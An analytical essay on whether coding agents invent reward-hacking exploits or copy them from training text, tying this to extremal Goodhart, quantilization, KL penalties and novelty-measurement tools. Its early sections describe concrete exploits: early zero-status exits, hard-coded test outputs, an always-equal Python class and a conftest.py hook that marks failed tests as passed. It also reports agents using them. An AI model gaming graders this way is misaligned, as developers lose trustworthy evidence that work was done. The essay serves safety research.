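# Whether language-model agents discover their exploits or imitate them from training text

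## What agent exploits are and where they could come from

A language-model agent is a large language model running inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Companies train and test these agents largely on programming, because a computer can check a program without a human. Agents sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for example by ending the program before any test has run or by editing the file that records the results. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a single instance is an exploit. Where exploits come from is an open question. A model may reproduce a trick from somebody's code or a forum thread, combine pieces it encountered separately, or find an exploit by trial and error. The answer affects how well people can predict exploits and whether exploits are evidence of extremal Goodhart, the failure in which selecting for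 a measure leads to cases where the measure's observed relation to the goal no longer holds.

### Training, proxies and goals

An exploit could enter a model at any stage of its training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection that includes public code, software documentation and programmers' forums. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. RL needs no worked solutions. The model's attempts vary because it samples its words at random from a probability distribution. This variation is called exploration, and RL can strengthen only the behaviour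 it produces.

For software tasks, the score usually comes from a test suite. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard way to build these tasks. Developers find a public repository in which someone reported an issue and later fixed it, restore the code to a point before the fix, and give the agent the issue report. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

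Passing those tests is a proxy, the measured quantity that training optimizes. The designer's goal is a correct fix. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives other examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence. An exploit is an action that scores well on the proxy without achieving the goal. The training algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution.

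Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, confirm a hack only when the submitted code contains one of three known mechanisms, passes the ordinary grader, and fails a stricter grader that runs the bare solution in isolation and compares its output with the expected text. Any one of these checks can mislead on its own. For instance, suspicious code may sit unused in a correct program, or the strict grader may reject a submission for an unrelated reason. But the combined rule is less useful for studying where exploits come from, because it recognizes only mechanisms already on the researchers' list. A newly invented exploit would appear, at best, as an unexplained gap between the two graders' pass rates.

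### Four stock exploits

When a program ends, it passes a number called the exit status to the operating system, and by convention zero means success. A submission can end the whole test process with status zero before the tests record a failure, and a grader that checks only the exit status will count a pass. Programmers often write early exits, such as in a script that stops with status zero because it has no files to process.

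An agent that can see the tests can write a function that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. This resembles a stub, which Fowler (2007) describes in *Mocks Aren't Stubs* as a stand-in component that gives canned answers to the calls a test makes. Fowler also describes a closer parallel from one style of test-driven development, where the programmer writes the test before the code. If a component needs something from a neighbour that does not exist yet, the programmer hard-codes exactly the response the test requires, sees the test pass, and then replaces the hard-coded response with proper code. An agent that hard-codes its answers follows this accepted practice but omits the final replacement. The line between hard-coding and legitimate optimization is not always clear. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking, Gabor, Lynch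 and Rosenfeld (2025) tell their judge model that hard-coded outputs are hacking but that spotting a pattern in the input and returning a precomputed answer "may be valid optimization".

The always-equal object takes more knowledge of the language. Python lets the author of a class decide what equality means for its objects, so a few lines suffice to make one that equals everything:

```python
class Always:
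    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

If a submission returns an object that compares equal to everything, a test that compares it with the expected value passes. Python's standard library includes such an object for legitimate use. Its *unittest.mock* module, which builds imitation objects that check how other code calls them, provides `ANY` so that a test can ignore an argument that does not matter. A small package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, provides a constant `Anything` for the same purpose.

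Finally, an agent can alter the test report. The test runner pytest loads a project's configuration file, `conftest.py`, and runs functions from it, called hooks, at set points during testing. A hook can rewrite the outcome of a failed test so that the report lists it as passed. Projects also use the file for ordinary purposes, such as keeping fixtures (shared code that prepares the conditions for a test), and pytest's *Basic patterns and examples* shows a hook that changes the command-line arguments so that tests always run in several processes. When Hu and colleagues gave coding agents another agent's submissions as reference material, most of the agents that copied any exploits copied the `conftest.py` one more often than the early exit. The researchers think this is because the file looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit call has no apparent connection with the problem.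 That is plausible, but the two exploits came from different source models, which could explain part of the result.

### Four routes into a model's behaviour

The simplest way for an agent to acquire an exploit is by imitation. Someone wrote the exploit down, the text ended up in the pretraining data, and the model reproduces it on a similar task. The text may not need to include a full demonstration, because documentation that explains how a process ends, or what a pytest hook can change, already contains most of what an agent needs.

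An exploit can also arise by accident during RL, when the model happens to take an action that scores well and training makes that action more frequent. Rogero cites older systems that learned this way, including a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing a race. Those systems had no training text to imitate. In a language model, training can reinforce even a very rare accident. An exploit that occurs once in ten thousand attempts would probably escape notice in casual use, but an RL run of a million attempts would contain about a hundred instances even if training had not yet made it more frequent.

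A model can also generalize from exploits it learned on other tasks. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacking and found that the models then hacked in ways the demonstrations had not covered. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. Training on some kinds raised the rate of hacking on kinds that the researchers had held out. The researchers could keep those exploits out of the extra training but not out of pretraining, so the models may have extended a general idea to new cases, or they may have become readier to use tricks they already knew. Gui attributes much of the answer-hunting in current coding models to shortcuts learned in leaky RL environments, which would involve both accident and generalization.

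The last possible source is the task itself: the agent reads the files it was given and works out what would pass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of hard-coding that arise this way. In one, the agent opens the file of test cases and copies the expected outputs into its program. In the other, it special-cases a worked example from the problem statement without opening any files. Rogero also reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one excerpt, the model notes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns, and it decides to return success immediately when the input is empty. The details of that exploit came from the task, but the idea of reporting success without doing the work may well have come from elsewhere.

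A single exploit can come from several of these routes. RL explains why an exploit became common, but not where the first sampled instance came from. A rare exploit that looks accidental may come from a forum post the model partly memorised. Hu and colleagues favour this explanation for coding agents. They suggest that models may already know how process termination and test hooks affect a grader, and that RL then draws out and amplifies that knowledge.

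### From recall to discovery

Agents' exploits can be placed on a four-step scale according to how far they go beyond the training text. In recall, the agent produces an exploit that the text describes or shows in nearly the same form. In adaptation, it applies a known exploit, with the same underlying idea, in a setting where the text does not show it. In recombination, it combines known techniques into an exploit that the text does not contain as a whole. In discovery, it uses reasoning or trial and error to reach an exploit whose underlying idea is in neither the training text nor the prompt.

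A hypothetical case shows how recalling an exploit differs from adapting one. Suppose the training text includes a post explaining that one line at the top of a Python file ends a test run with a success status. A model that writes that line to pass a Python grader has recalled the exploit. Now suppose the task is in Fortran, and no training document shows the trick in that language. A model that finds the Fortran statement for stopping a program with status zero and puts it in the same place has adapted the exploit.

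In the next hypothetical case, the grader checks the exit status and also requires a results file that lists every test as passed. The training text describes early exits and, in separate documents, the format of such results files. The model writes a false results file and then exits with status zero. This is recombination, because neither step would pass alone and no training document combines them.

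As an example of discovery, suppose a custom grader picks its test inputs at random but, through a programmer's oversight, uses the length of the submitted file as the random seed. This flaw appears in neither the agent's training text nor its prompt. The agent submits several versions of its program and finds that adding a comment changes which tests fail. It then adds blank lines until the grader picks only inputs that its faulty program can handle.

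A sceptic could move even this last example down the scale to adaptation by describing it as shopping for a lucky random seed, which researchers have been known to do with their own experiments. Every exploit has a precedent if the description is loose enough (“find what the grader depends on and change it”), while a strict enough description makes even a renamed variable new. The scale is therefore useful only if whoever applies it decides how finely to describe a working idea before looking at the results. Discovery, the top step, is also difficult to confirm in practice because it requires that something be absent from a very large body of text, and absence is much harder to establish than presence.

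### Knowledge, propensity and precedent

Whether a model knows an exploit, whether it is inclined to use it, and whether anyone had used it before are separate questions, but an answer to one is often presented as an answer to another. Here, a model knows an exploit if it can produce it when asked. Its propensity is how readily it uses the exploit when the task allows it without asking for it.

EleutherAI found that after training on some kinds of exploit, Qwen models hacked more on the held-out kinds only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not the prompt asked. A test without the request would have shown no significant gain for Qwen, which could have been misread as evidence that Qwen had learned nothing transferable.

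A low exploit rate is hard to interpret by itself, as the copying experiment by Hu and colleagues shows. Each agent received ten passing submissions that a source agent favouring the `conftest.py` exploit had written for other tasks. Confirmed hacks then made up about 85 per cent of the submissions from Claude Opus 4.7 and about 77 per cent of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 0.4 per cent for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far smaller model. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer and had been shown the exploit, so its low rate seems to reflect a low propensity to use it. The smaller model may have failed to recognize or build the exploit.

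Training text can also make a model more or less likely to hack without teaching it a technique. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that discuss the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to hack rewards but never demonstrate a hack. The model then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. They call the results preliminary. If the results hold, when a model's behaviour matches its training text, the text may have taught it the hack, or may only have made it more likely to use one it got from another source.

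Precedent concerns only what people have done before, so it doesn't answer either of the other questions. A programmer may have published an exploit on a page that never entered the training text, and a model that reaches it by trial and error has still discovered it. An exploit may also lack precedent only because the grader is too new for anyone to have exploited it, even though the technique needed is commonly taught in textbooks.

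Whether an action counts as ordinary or novel also depends on the reference distribution, which is the collection of cases it is compared with, together with their frequencies. For example, objects that equal everything are ordinary in test code, where programmers use them in place of expected values that do not matter. An agent that returns such an object as its answer to a shortest-route problem has put it in the code being tested instead of in the test. Two reasonable choices of reference distribution then lead to opposite conclusions about the same three lines of code. They are ordinary among all uses of always-equal objects in Python, but probably very rare among the answers that programmers have submitted to shortest-route problems, where they may never have occurred.

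## What extremal Goodhart requires, and whether an imitated exploit can show it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart made it about monetary policy in 1975, and later writers applied it to exam grades, executive pay and machine learning. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) separated four mechanisms behind such collapses, including extremal Goodhart. Whether a copied exploit can be an instance of extremal Goodhart depends on details of the definition that informal discussion usually skips.

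### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant illustrates the four types with height and basketball. A randomly chosen seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best professional, who may be nine inches shorter, because selecting for height also selects for the difference between height and ability. This is regressional Goodhart, and it occurs whenever a proxy is inexact. An example of causal Goodhart is taking up basketball to grow taller. Skill and height correlate, but improving skill does not increase height. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals, such as players who lie about their height once they know scouts select for it.

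The example of extremal Goodhart is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11. Height helps a basketball player within the ordinary range, but Wadlow's came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Cases where the proxy is extreme may differ in kind from those in which people observed the correlation.

Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example. The proxy M and the goal G are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, except that he deletes every point outside a large circle, which represents a limit on what is feasible. Someone who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest M will usually get a high G as well. But with enough draws, the highest M lies near the edge of the circle, at a point where G is close to zero.

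Suppose both quantities have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5. A point with M = 3 typically has a G of about 2.4, which is well inside the circle. At M = 4.9, the correlation alone would predict a G of 3.9, but G can't exceed 1 inside the circle. A sampler would need tens of trillions of draws to find a point with M that high, so the proxy remains useful until selection is very strong.

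*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar geometry in reinforcement learning. How often a policy takes each action in each state defines a point inside a many-sided solid. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Across many small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. An algorithm computed these policies without human examples, so this kind of failure can occur when there is nothing to copy.

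Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define extremal Goodhart as selection that pushes a system into a region where old relationships no longer hold, and they distinguish two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough where people made their observations:

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here s is a state of the system, and G′(s) is an error that depends on the state. A straight line may fit a short stretch of a curve well, for example, but selecting for high values on the line leads away from that stretch. In a change in regime, the relation itself differs on the two sides of a boundary a:

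G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit.

Both forms have counterparts among coding exploits. A test suite is a simplified version of a specification. A program written in good faith that passes ten examples nearly always handles the general case, but this approximation fails for a program that hard-codes the ten expected outputs. An early exit looks more like a change in regime, because the score no longer comes from comparing outputs.

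### The argument from imitation

Extremal Goodhart requires selection to move outside the region where people saw the proxy and the goal agree. An exploit that programmers already write lies inside that region, so an agent that copies it provides no evidence of extremal Goodhart. If this argument is right, a model that ends a test run early because it has read about the trick shows only that models imitate, and researchers should look for exploits that nobody wrote down.

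The premise about what extremal Goodhart requires follows Manheim and Garrabrant closely. Their definition of a Goodhart effect as something that optimization causes also gives the argument some extra support. If an untrained model produces an exploit on its first attempt, before anyone has selected anything by its score, the model has made a bad attempt, but no Goodhart effect of any type has occurred. A Goodhart effect begins when a developer keeps or reinforces that attempt because it passed.

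The premise about human-written exploits is much weaker, because it conflates what people have written with the cases in which people saw that a high score meant good work. A forum post explaining how to end a test run early is human-written, but it hardly shows the proxy matching the goal and, if anything, shows that the two can diverge.

### Three reference distributions

Specifying which cases define the ordinary region could repair the argument. At least three sets of cases could define it: the pretraining text, attempts at the task by the starting model (the model when RL begins), and the cases on which the designer checked the proxy.

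Early exits are common in the pretraining text. But nobody ran this grader on that text, so nobody observed whether its scores tracked the goal there. The text is therefore much better evidence of what a model may know than of whether a score is reliable.

The starting model's attempts are a better baseline for judging whether an exploit is rare, because RL selects from them. An exploit that is common in public code may still be rare among these attempts. A capable model might also read the grader's source, notice a flaw that no document describes, and use it in a third of its attempts. That exploit would be a discovery, but it would be common among the model's attempts and would need very little selection to become dominant.

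The designer's checks are usually the narrowest of the three. If the designer of one of Gui's repository tasks ran the hidden tests only on the old and repaired code, the region where anyone saw the score agree with the goal contains only those two programs. Neither interferes with the test runner, so a submission that rewrites the test report is outside the region, even if thousands of programmers have published similar code.

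In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a reason to prefer something like the designer's checks. They argue that designers usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and choose a reward that captures the objective under it. In their traffic example, a designer might reward average speed because, with typical human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Their formal definition requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. For states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits, the two may differ by any amount.

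Garrabrant's definition also refers to the worlds in which someone observed the correlation. That fits the designer's checks better than it fits a web crawl, though I wouldn't rely too heavily on the wording.

A published exploit does differ from an unpublished one, because the designer could have known about it and tested for it. Testing would have shown that the proxy fails there, and the designer could have fixed the grader before training began.

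### Extreme scores or improbable actions

"Extremal" suggests the tail of a distribution but doesn't specify which one. In Garrabrant's circle and in the formula for a change in regime, the problem starts at high values of the proxy. A pass/fail reward has no such values, since an honest solution and an exploit both receive the maximum score of 1. If extremal Goodhart requires extreme scores, then no exploit of a pass/fail grader can be an instance of it or evidence for it, whether the agent copied the exploit or discovered it.

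El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Optimizing the measure is more likely to damage the goal when the tail is long, meaning that huge discrepancies are not very rare. With a pass/fail score and a goal that is either met or not, the discrepancy can never exceed 1, so there is no long tail.

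The tail can instead consist of actions that are improbable under the reference distribution, whatever their score. Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition allows this because it is stated in terms of regions of states. Only their simple model of a regime change puts the boundary at a value of M. Extremal Goodhart can then occur with a pass/fail grader, because honest and dishonest passes lie in different regions even though they score the same. The drawback is that whether an attempt counts as extreme now depends entirely on the reference distribution.

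### Editing the grader

An agent that rewrites its own test report is hard to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which sets the metric directly without affecting learning. They call this metric manipulation and classify it as causal Goodhart. A `conftest.py` hook that changes failed tests to passed ones in the test report does much the same thing.

However, a footnote limits the example to a teacher who is also the regulator, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's term for the party that has the goal and acts on the metric. In RL the regulator is the developer. When a regulator rewards someone else for a high metric, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect and count it as adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. In a normal cobra effect the agent changes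 the causal structure, for instance by manipulating the metric, while in a non-causal one it only applies selection pressure, which leads to extremal or regressional Goodhart.

"Adversarial" identifies who caused the failure, while the other labels describe how it happened, so a single exploit can earn both kinds of label. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad for this reason. It suggests a narrower category, corrupted information, for agents with enough influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. Editing a test report fits that description well.

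Under Garrabrant's test, a problem is causal Goodhart if it goes away when one samples worlds with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. Suppose a developer draws ten thousand attempts from a model, does no training, and keeps those whose reports list every test as passed. If ten attempts rewrote the report, the developer keeps all ten. The exploit remains under sampling alone, so by this test it is not causal Goodhart. But if the developer draws only from attempts that did not rewrite the report, the exploit is gone, and by the same test it is causal Goodhart.

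The answers differ because the agent intervenes within an attempt, while the developer selects among finished attempts. Garrabrant's example of a setting without causal Goodhart is choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since the choice does not affect how an algorithm performs. This example assumes that no algorithm can write to the score. When an agent can, causal manipulation and selection occur together. Calling the agent's edit to the score causal does not settle whether selection has also left the region where the designer checked the proxy.

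### Selecting on a pass

To see what selection does to an exploit that is already present, suppose that a starting model passes a hard task with an honest solution in 0.4 per cent of its attempts, passes with an exploit in another 0.1 per cent, and fails the rest. These rates are invented, but experimenters can measure real ones by sampling a model before RL.

A developer who keeps only passing attempts keeps one in 200. Each bit of selection halves the possibilities, so this is about 7.6 bits of selection (log₂ 200). Drawing more attempts raises the chance that at least one passes, from 63 per cent with 200 attempts to over 99 per cent with 1,000. But all passing attempts get the same score, so a larger pool gives the developer no way to choose a better one. The expected share of exploits among the passing attempts is 20 per cent regardless of the pool's size.

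Selection has not weakened the relation between proxy and goal here. Four in five passes were honest solutions before selection, and the same share are now. Honest success has risen from 0.4 per cent to 80 per cent. Measured against the starting model's attempts, this is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for the proxy also selects for some of its error. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* would not count it as Goodhart at all, because the measure is only as imperfect as it was before. Nor is it reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define the term, because they require the true reward to fall below that of the base policy.

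The result is very different if the grader also rewards speed and an exploit that exits immediately always runs faster than an honest solution. The top 0.1 per cent of attempts then consists entirely of exploits, so strengthening the selection from 7.6 bits to about 10 bits reduces honest success from 80 per cent to zero. The regime changes at the speed of the fastest honest program, even if the model copied the early exit word for word from a forum. An imitated exploit can therefore show extremal Goodhart even when the starting model's own attempts are the reference distribution.

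Averages over tasks can also mislead. Suppose the exploit works in 0.1 per cent of attempts on every task, while honest solutions pass in 0.8 per cent of attempts on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average rates are the same as before. But if the developer keeps one passing attempt per task, exploits make up a ninth of the kept attempts on the easier tasks, all of them on the harder tasks, and about 56 per cent overall.

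### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 as a way to optimize a proxy without fully maximizing it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) states the central bound that a quantilizer chooses an action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability in the base distribution.

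A 0.1-quantilizer can thus make no action more than ten times as probable as it was in the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful, as long as those actions are rare enough or mild enough in the base distribution.

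Applied to the example, with ties broken at random, quantilization gives these rates:

| Fraction kept (q) | Honest passes | Exploits | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The bound holds in every row, and the exploit rate equals it down to q = 0.005. A developer can make exploits rarer by keeping a larger fraction, but honest passes become rarer in the same proportion. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a billion attempts would be much rarer, with a probability of at most one in five million at q = 0.005.

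The guarantee assumes that the reward function penalizes failures that are common in the base distribution, and a common exploit is a failure it doesn't penalize. The post *When to use quantilization* explains the assumption through a teacher who writes a reward function and also demonstrates the task. The teacher may forget to penalize some possible failures, but should not forget those that appear often in the demonstrations. If the base distribution is a language model that learned from public code, the demonstrations include other people's exploits. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from such models, similarly argues that an unsafe training distribution matters more than the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering.

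Carey's experiments had mixed results even with human demonstrations of simple tasks. He compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with RL on three games whose proxy rewards could be gamed, such as a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The quantilizers achieved a better true reward than RL in all three games. In one game, only the strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1 per cent, did substantially better than imitation. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

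### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

Developers more often limit optimization with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here Q is the starting model's distribution over attempts and P is the trained model's. In the example, keeping only the attempts that pass gives a divergence of 7.6 bits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls limiting this divergence the consensus recipe against over-optimization.

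An appendix to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives the policy that best balances reward U against the penalty. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(λU), where λ grows as the penalty weakens. The factor depends only on the reward, which is the same for an honest pass and an exploit, so their ratio remains four to one however strong the penalty is. If the penalty is set so that half of all attempts pass, 40 per cent of attempts are honest passes and 10 per cent are exploits, as in the table's row for q = 0.01.

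Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises making rare behaviour common more heavily, and they found that it often gave a higher true reward. But when applied to whole attempts, it also treats two attempts with equal rewards alike, so it would not change the four-to-one ratio either.

The main result of Kwa and colleagues concerns rewards without an upper limit. They split the proxy reward into true utility plus an error, and consider errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially. A policy can then take outcomes with a reward above some huge threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, for a fixed c. Because each of these outcomes has a reward of at least t, the average reward rises by about c. As t grows, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model shrinks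 towards zero. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence, while utility is no better than at the start.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty increases utility without limit. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with unusually high reward, and a policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its outputs would have had a divergence of 13.35 nats (about 19 bits) and gained only 0.026 in reward.

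A pass/fail grader gives a bounded reward, which prevents the catastrophic case. But it also violates the independence assumption behind the reassuring result, because the error in the example is 1 for an exploit and 0 for everything else, so it occurs only where the goal has failed. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and they show that a weaker assumption, that the error averages zero at every level of utility, is not enough. The theory therefore does not rule out the 20 per cent in the example.

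Real training may also depart from the calculated optimum. A neural network uses the same parameters for every task, so training could reinforce a short exploit that works everywhere on thousands of tasks at once, while each honest solution is different. This could shift the ratio towards exploits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn that optimization methods differ greatly in how they use KL, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while using little KL. One bit of KL in an RL run is therefore not directly comparable with one bit of selection by sampling. Researchers have run RL on exploitable tasks with and without the penalty, and their results are a better guide than the formula.

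There is also no obvious way to set the budget. Aouad and colleagues find that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train a reward model, because more data makes the proxy reliable over a wider range. The resulting scaling law fitted closely in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons. But a test suite is not built from human comparisons, so collecting more of them would not fix a flaw in it.

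### Remedies for an exploit that is already common

Quantilization and KL penalties both use the starting model as a standard of acceptable behaviour, so they are most useful against exploits that the starting model almost never produces. The protection comes from limiting drift, because nobody has evidence about the score for behaviour that the starting model never produces. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows in a proof that the assumed correlation between proxy and true reward imposes no constraint for actions that the reference policy never takes.

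To counter a common exploit, a developer has to make it rarer relative to honest solutions or change the grader. In the example, making the exploit ten times rarer in the starting model would lower its share of passes from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Making honest solutions ten times more frequent would have the same effect, which suggests that training on easier tasks first could help. Running the tests where the agent cannot alter them removes the exploit's reward altogether, whether the model imitated the exploit or discovered it.

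### Whether origin decides the matter

The best argument for caring about an exploit's origin treats extremal Goodhart as a prediction that stronger optimization will reach failures nobody anticipated, in regions nobody examined. A copied exploit is evidence that the agent remembers a trick, which barely tests that prediction. People already knew the trick, a few bits of selection may be enough to bring it out, and a developer could have found it in the same text and fixed the flaw beforehand. Patching a long but finite list of known tricks might be an adequate defence if every exploit were a copy, but no list would be complete if agents invent new ones.

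The opposing view is that an exploit's origin doesn't affect whether it counts as extremal Goodhart, because the definition refers only to a proxy, a goal and a region where someone saw them agree. Wadlow's disorder would have broken the relation between height and basketball ability whether or not a medical textbook had described it. Likewise, if a designer checked a grader only on honest programs, and training then raises the score by filling the submissions with early exits, selection has left the region where the score was informative, and the score is useless to the designer whatever text the model had read.

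The second view fits the definition better, at least when the designer's checks are the reference distribution. The prediction about stronger optimization is a separate matter, and whether an exploit was copied or invented is a poor measure of how much selection it required. A copied exploit that the starting model produces once in a million attempts requires about 20 bits of selection, while an invented one that it uses in a third of its attempts requires fewer than two. Origin matters most for the practical question of whether a list of known tricks could ever be long enough, and answering that question requires evidence about what the training text contained.

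## What searching the training text and tracing influence can show

Researchers have two ways to look for an exploit's source in the training text. They can search the text for passages that resemble the exploit, which shows what the model could have copied, or they can use training-data attribution to estimate how the model would behave if it had trained on different text. Most work on both approaches has dealt with prose, facts and style, and neither is easy to apply to an agent's actions.

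### Unseen word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The simplest measure of an output's novelty is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the training corpus. McCoy and colleagues introduced this measure for language models in 2023. In a related 2024 analysis, Merrill and colleagues examined the probability a model assigns to n-grams in its training data.

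The result depends heavily on n. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used n-grams of four to six tokens, because a large corpus contains nearly every shorter sequence and almost none of the longer ones. They also wanted to exclude nonsense, which is full of unseen sequences. They therefore gave each output a quality score and took the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

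novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. An output with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

Padmakumar and colleagues had models write story endings, write lines of poetry, and solve physical problems with everyday objects, using 250 prompts from a separate dataset for each task. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers. The base models were less novel on average than the datasets' reference answers, mainly because their quality was lower. On the physical problems, the smallest model, OLMo-1B, had a quality score of 0.28, against 0.91 for the references. Instruction tuning helped, but unevenly. With n = 5, the tuned version of OLMo-7B had a novelty score of about 0.59 on poetry, above the references' 0.36, but about 0.56 on the physical problems, below the references'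 0.73.

The harmonic mean would add little for coding exploits. An exploit either passes the grader or fails, so its quality is 1 or 0. The combined score would discard exploits that don't work, which is useful, but it would rank the working ones in the same order as originality alone.

### Distance in meaning

A paraphrase can share no 5-grams with its source. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare meanings. They define the novelty of an output y as its smallest cosine distance from any document d in the corpus C:

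novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

The embedding function φ turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, so a text that closely paraphrases even one document has a novelty near zero.

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining corpora are public. They cut the corpora into overlapping 512-token chunks and computed a vector for each chunk. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks and rescored them with a slower, more precise model. The work took about 8,000 GPU hours.

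The raw similarity scores were hard to interpret because even human text certainly absent from the corpus was systematically similar to it. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the median for human text of the same kind and length. A calibrated score of 1 means the output is as similar to the corpus as new human writing usually is, and a higher score means the output is less novel. When the models continued a human document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without a document to continue, both resembled their corpora more closely.

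The instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models' correct answers to test questions were consistently more novel than the base models' correct answers. For example, when asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger base model wrote one sentence saying it is not harmful (calibrated score 4.88), while the tuned model gave advice about blockages (0.51, where lower means more novel). A person who compared 149 such pairs without seeing the scores agreed with the metric on 83 per cent of them.

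Davydov and colleagues describe their scores as relative indicators for sets of outputs, and warn against using them to identify memorized content or make claims about provenance. By that standard, the scores should not be used to decide whether a model recalled a particular exploit, because that is a claim about the provenance of a single output.

### Searching open corpora

Tracing a single output requires a search engine that covers the whole corpus. Infini-gram can find n-grams of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it, and finds a string by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on infini-gram to find the longest stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data, and ranks the documents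 that contain them.

These tools need the training text, which the developers of frontier models keep private. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the main exception. *Dolma* (2024) describes the open corpus of three trillion tokens used to train OLMo-1B, an early model. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) chose a later Olmo model because they knew of no other recent, competitive model family with public post-training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

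Researchers who study a closed model have to search a substitute for its training text, which can change the result. Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training increased n-gram originality, while an earlier study found that training on human feedback reduced it. They suggest the results may differ because the earlier study compared outputs with general internet text instead of the models' own training data.

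Searching an open corpus such as Dolma in place of a closed one gives better evidence that the closed corpus contains an exploit than that it lacks one. If Dolma contains a description of an exploit that many websites have copied, a closed corpus of similar age probably does too. But the closed corpus may also contain exploits that Dolma lacks, since it may be newer and include private or synthetic text.

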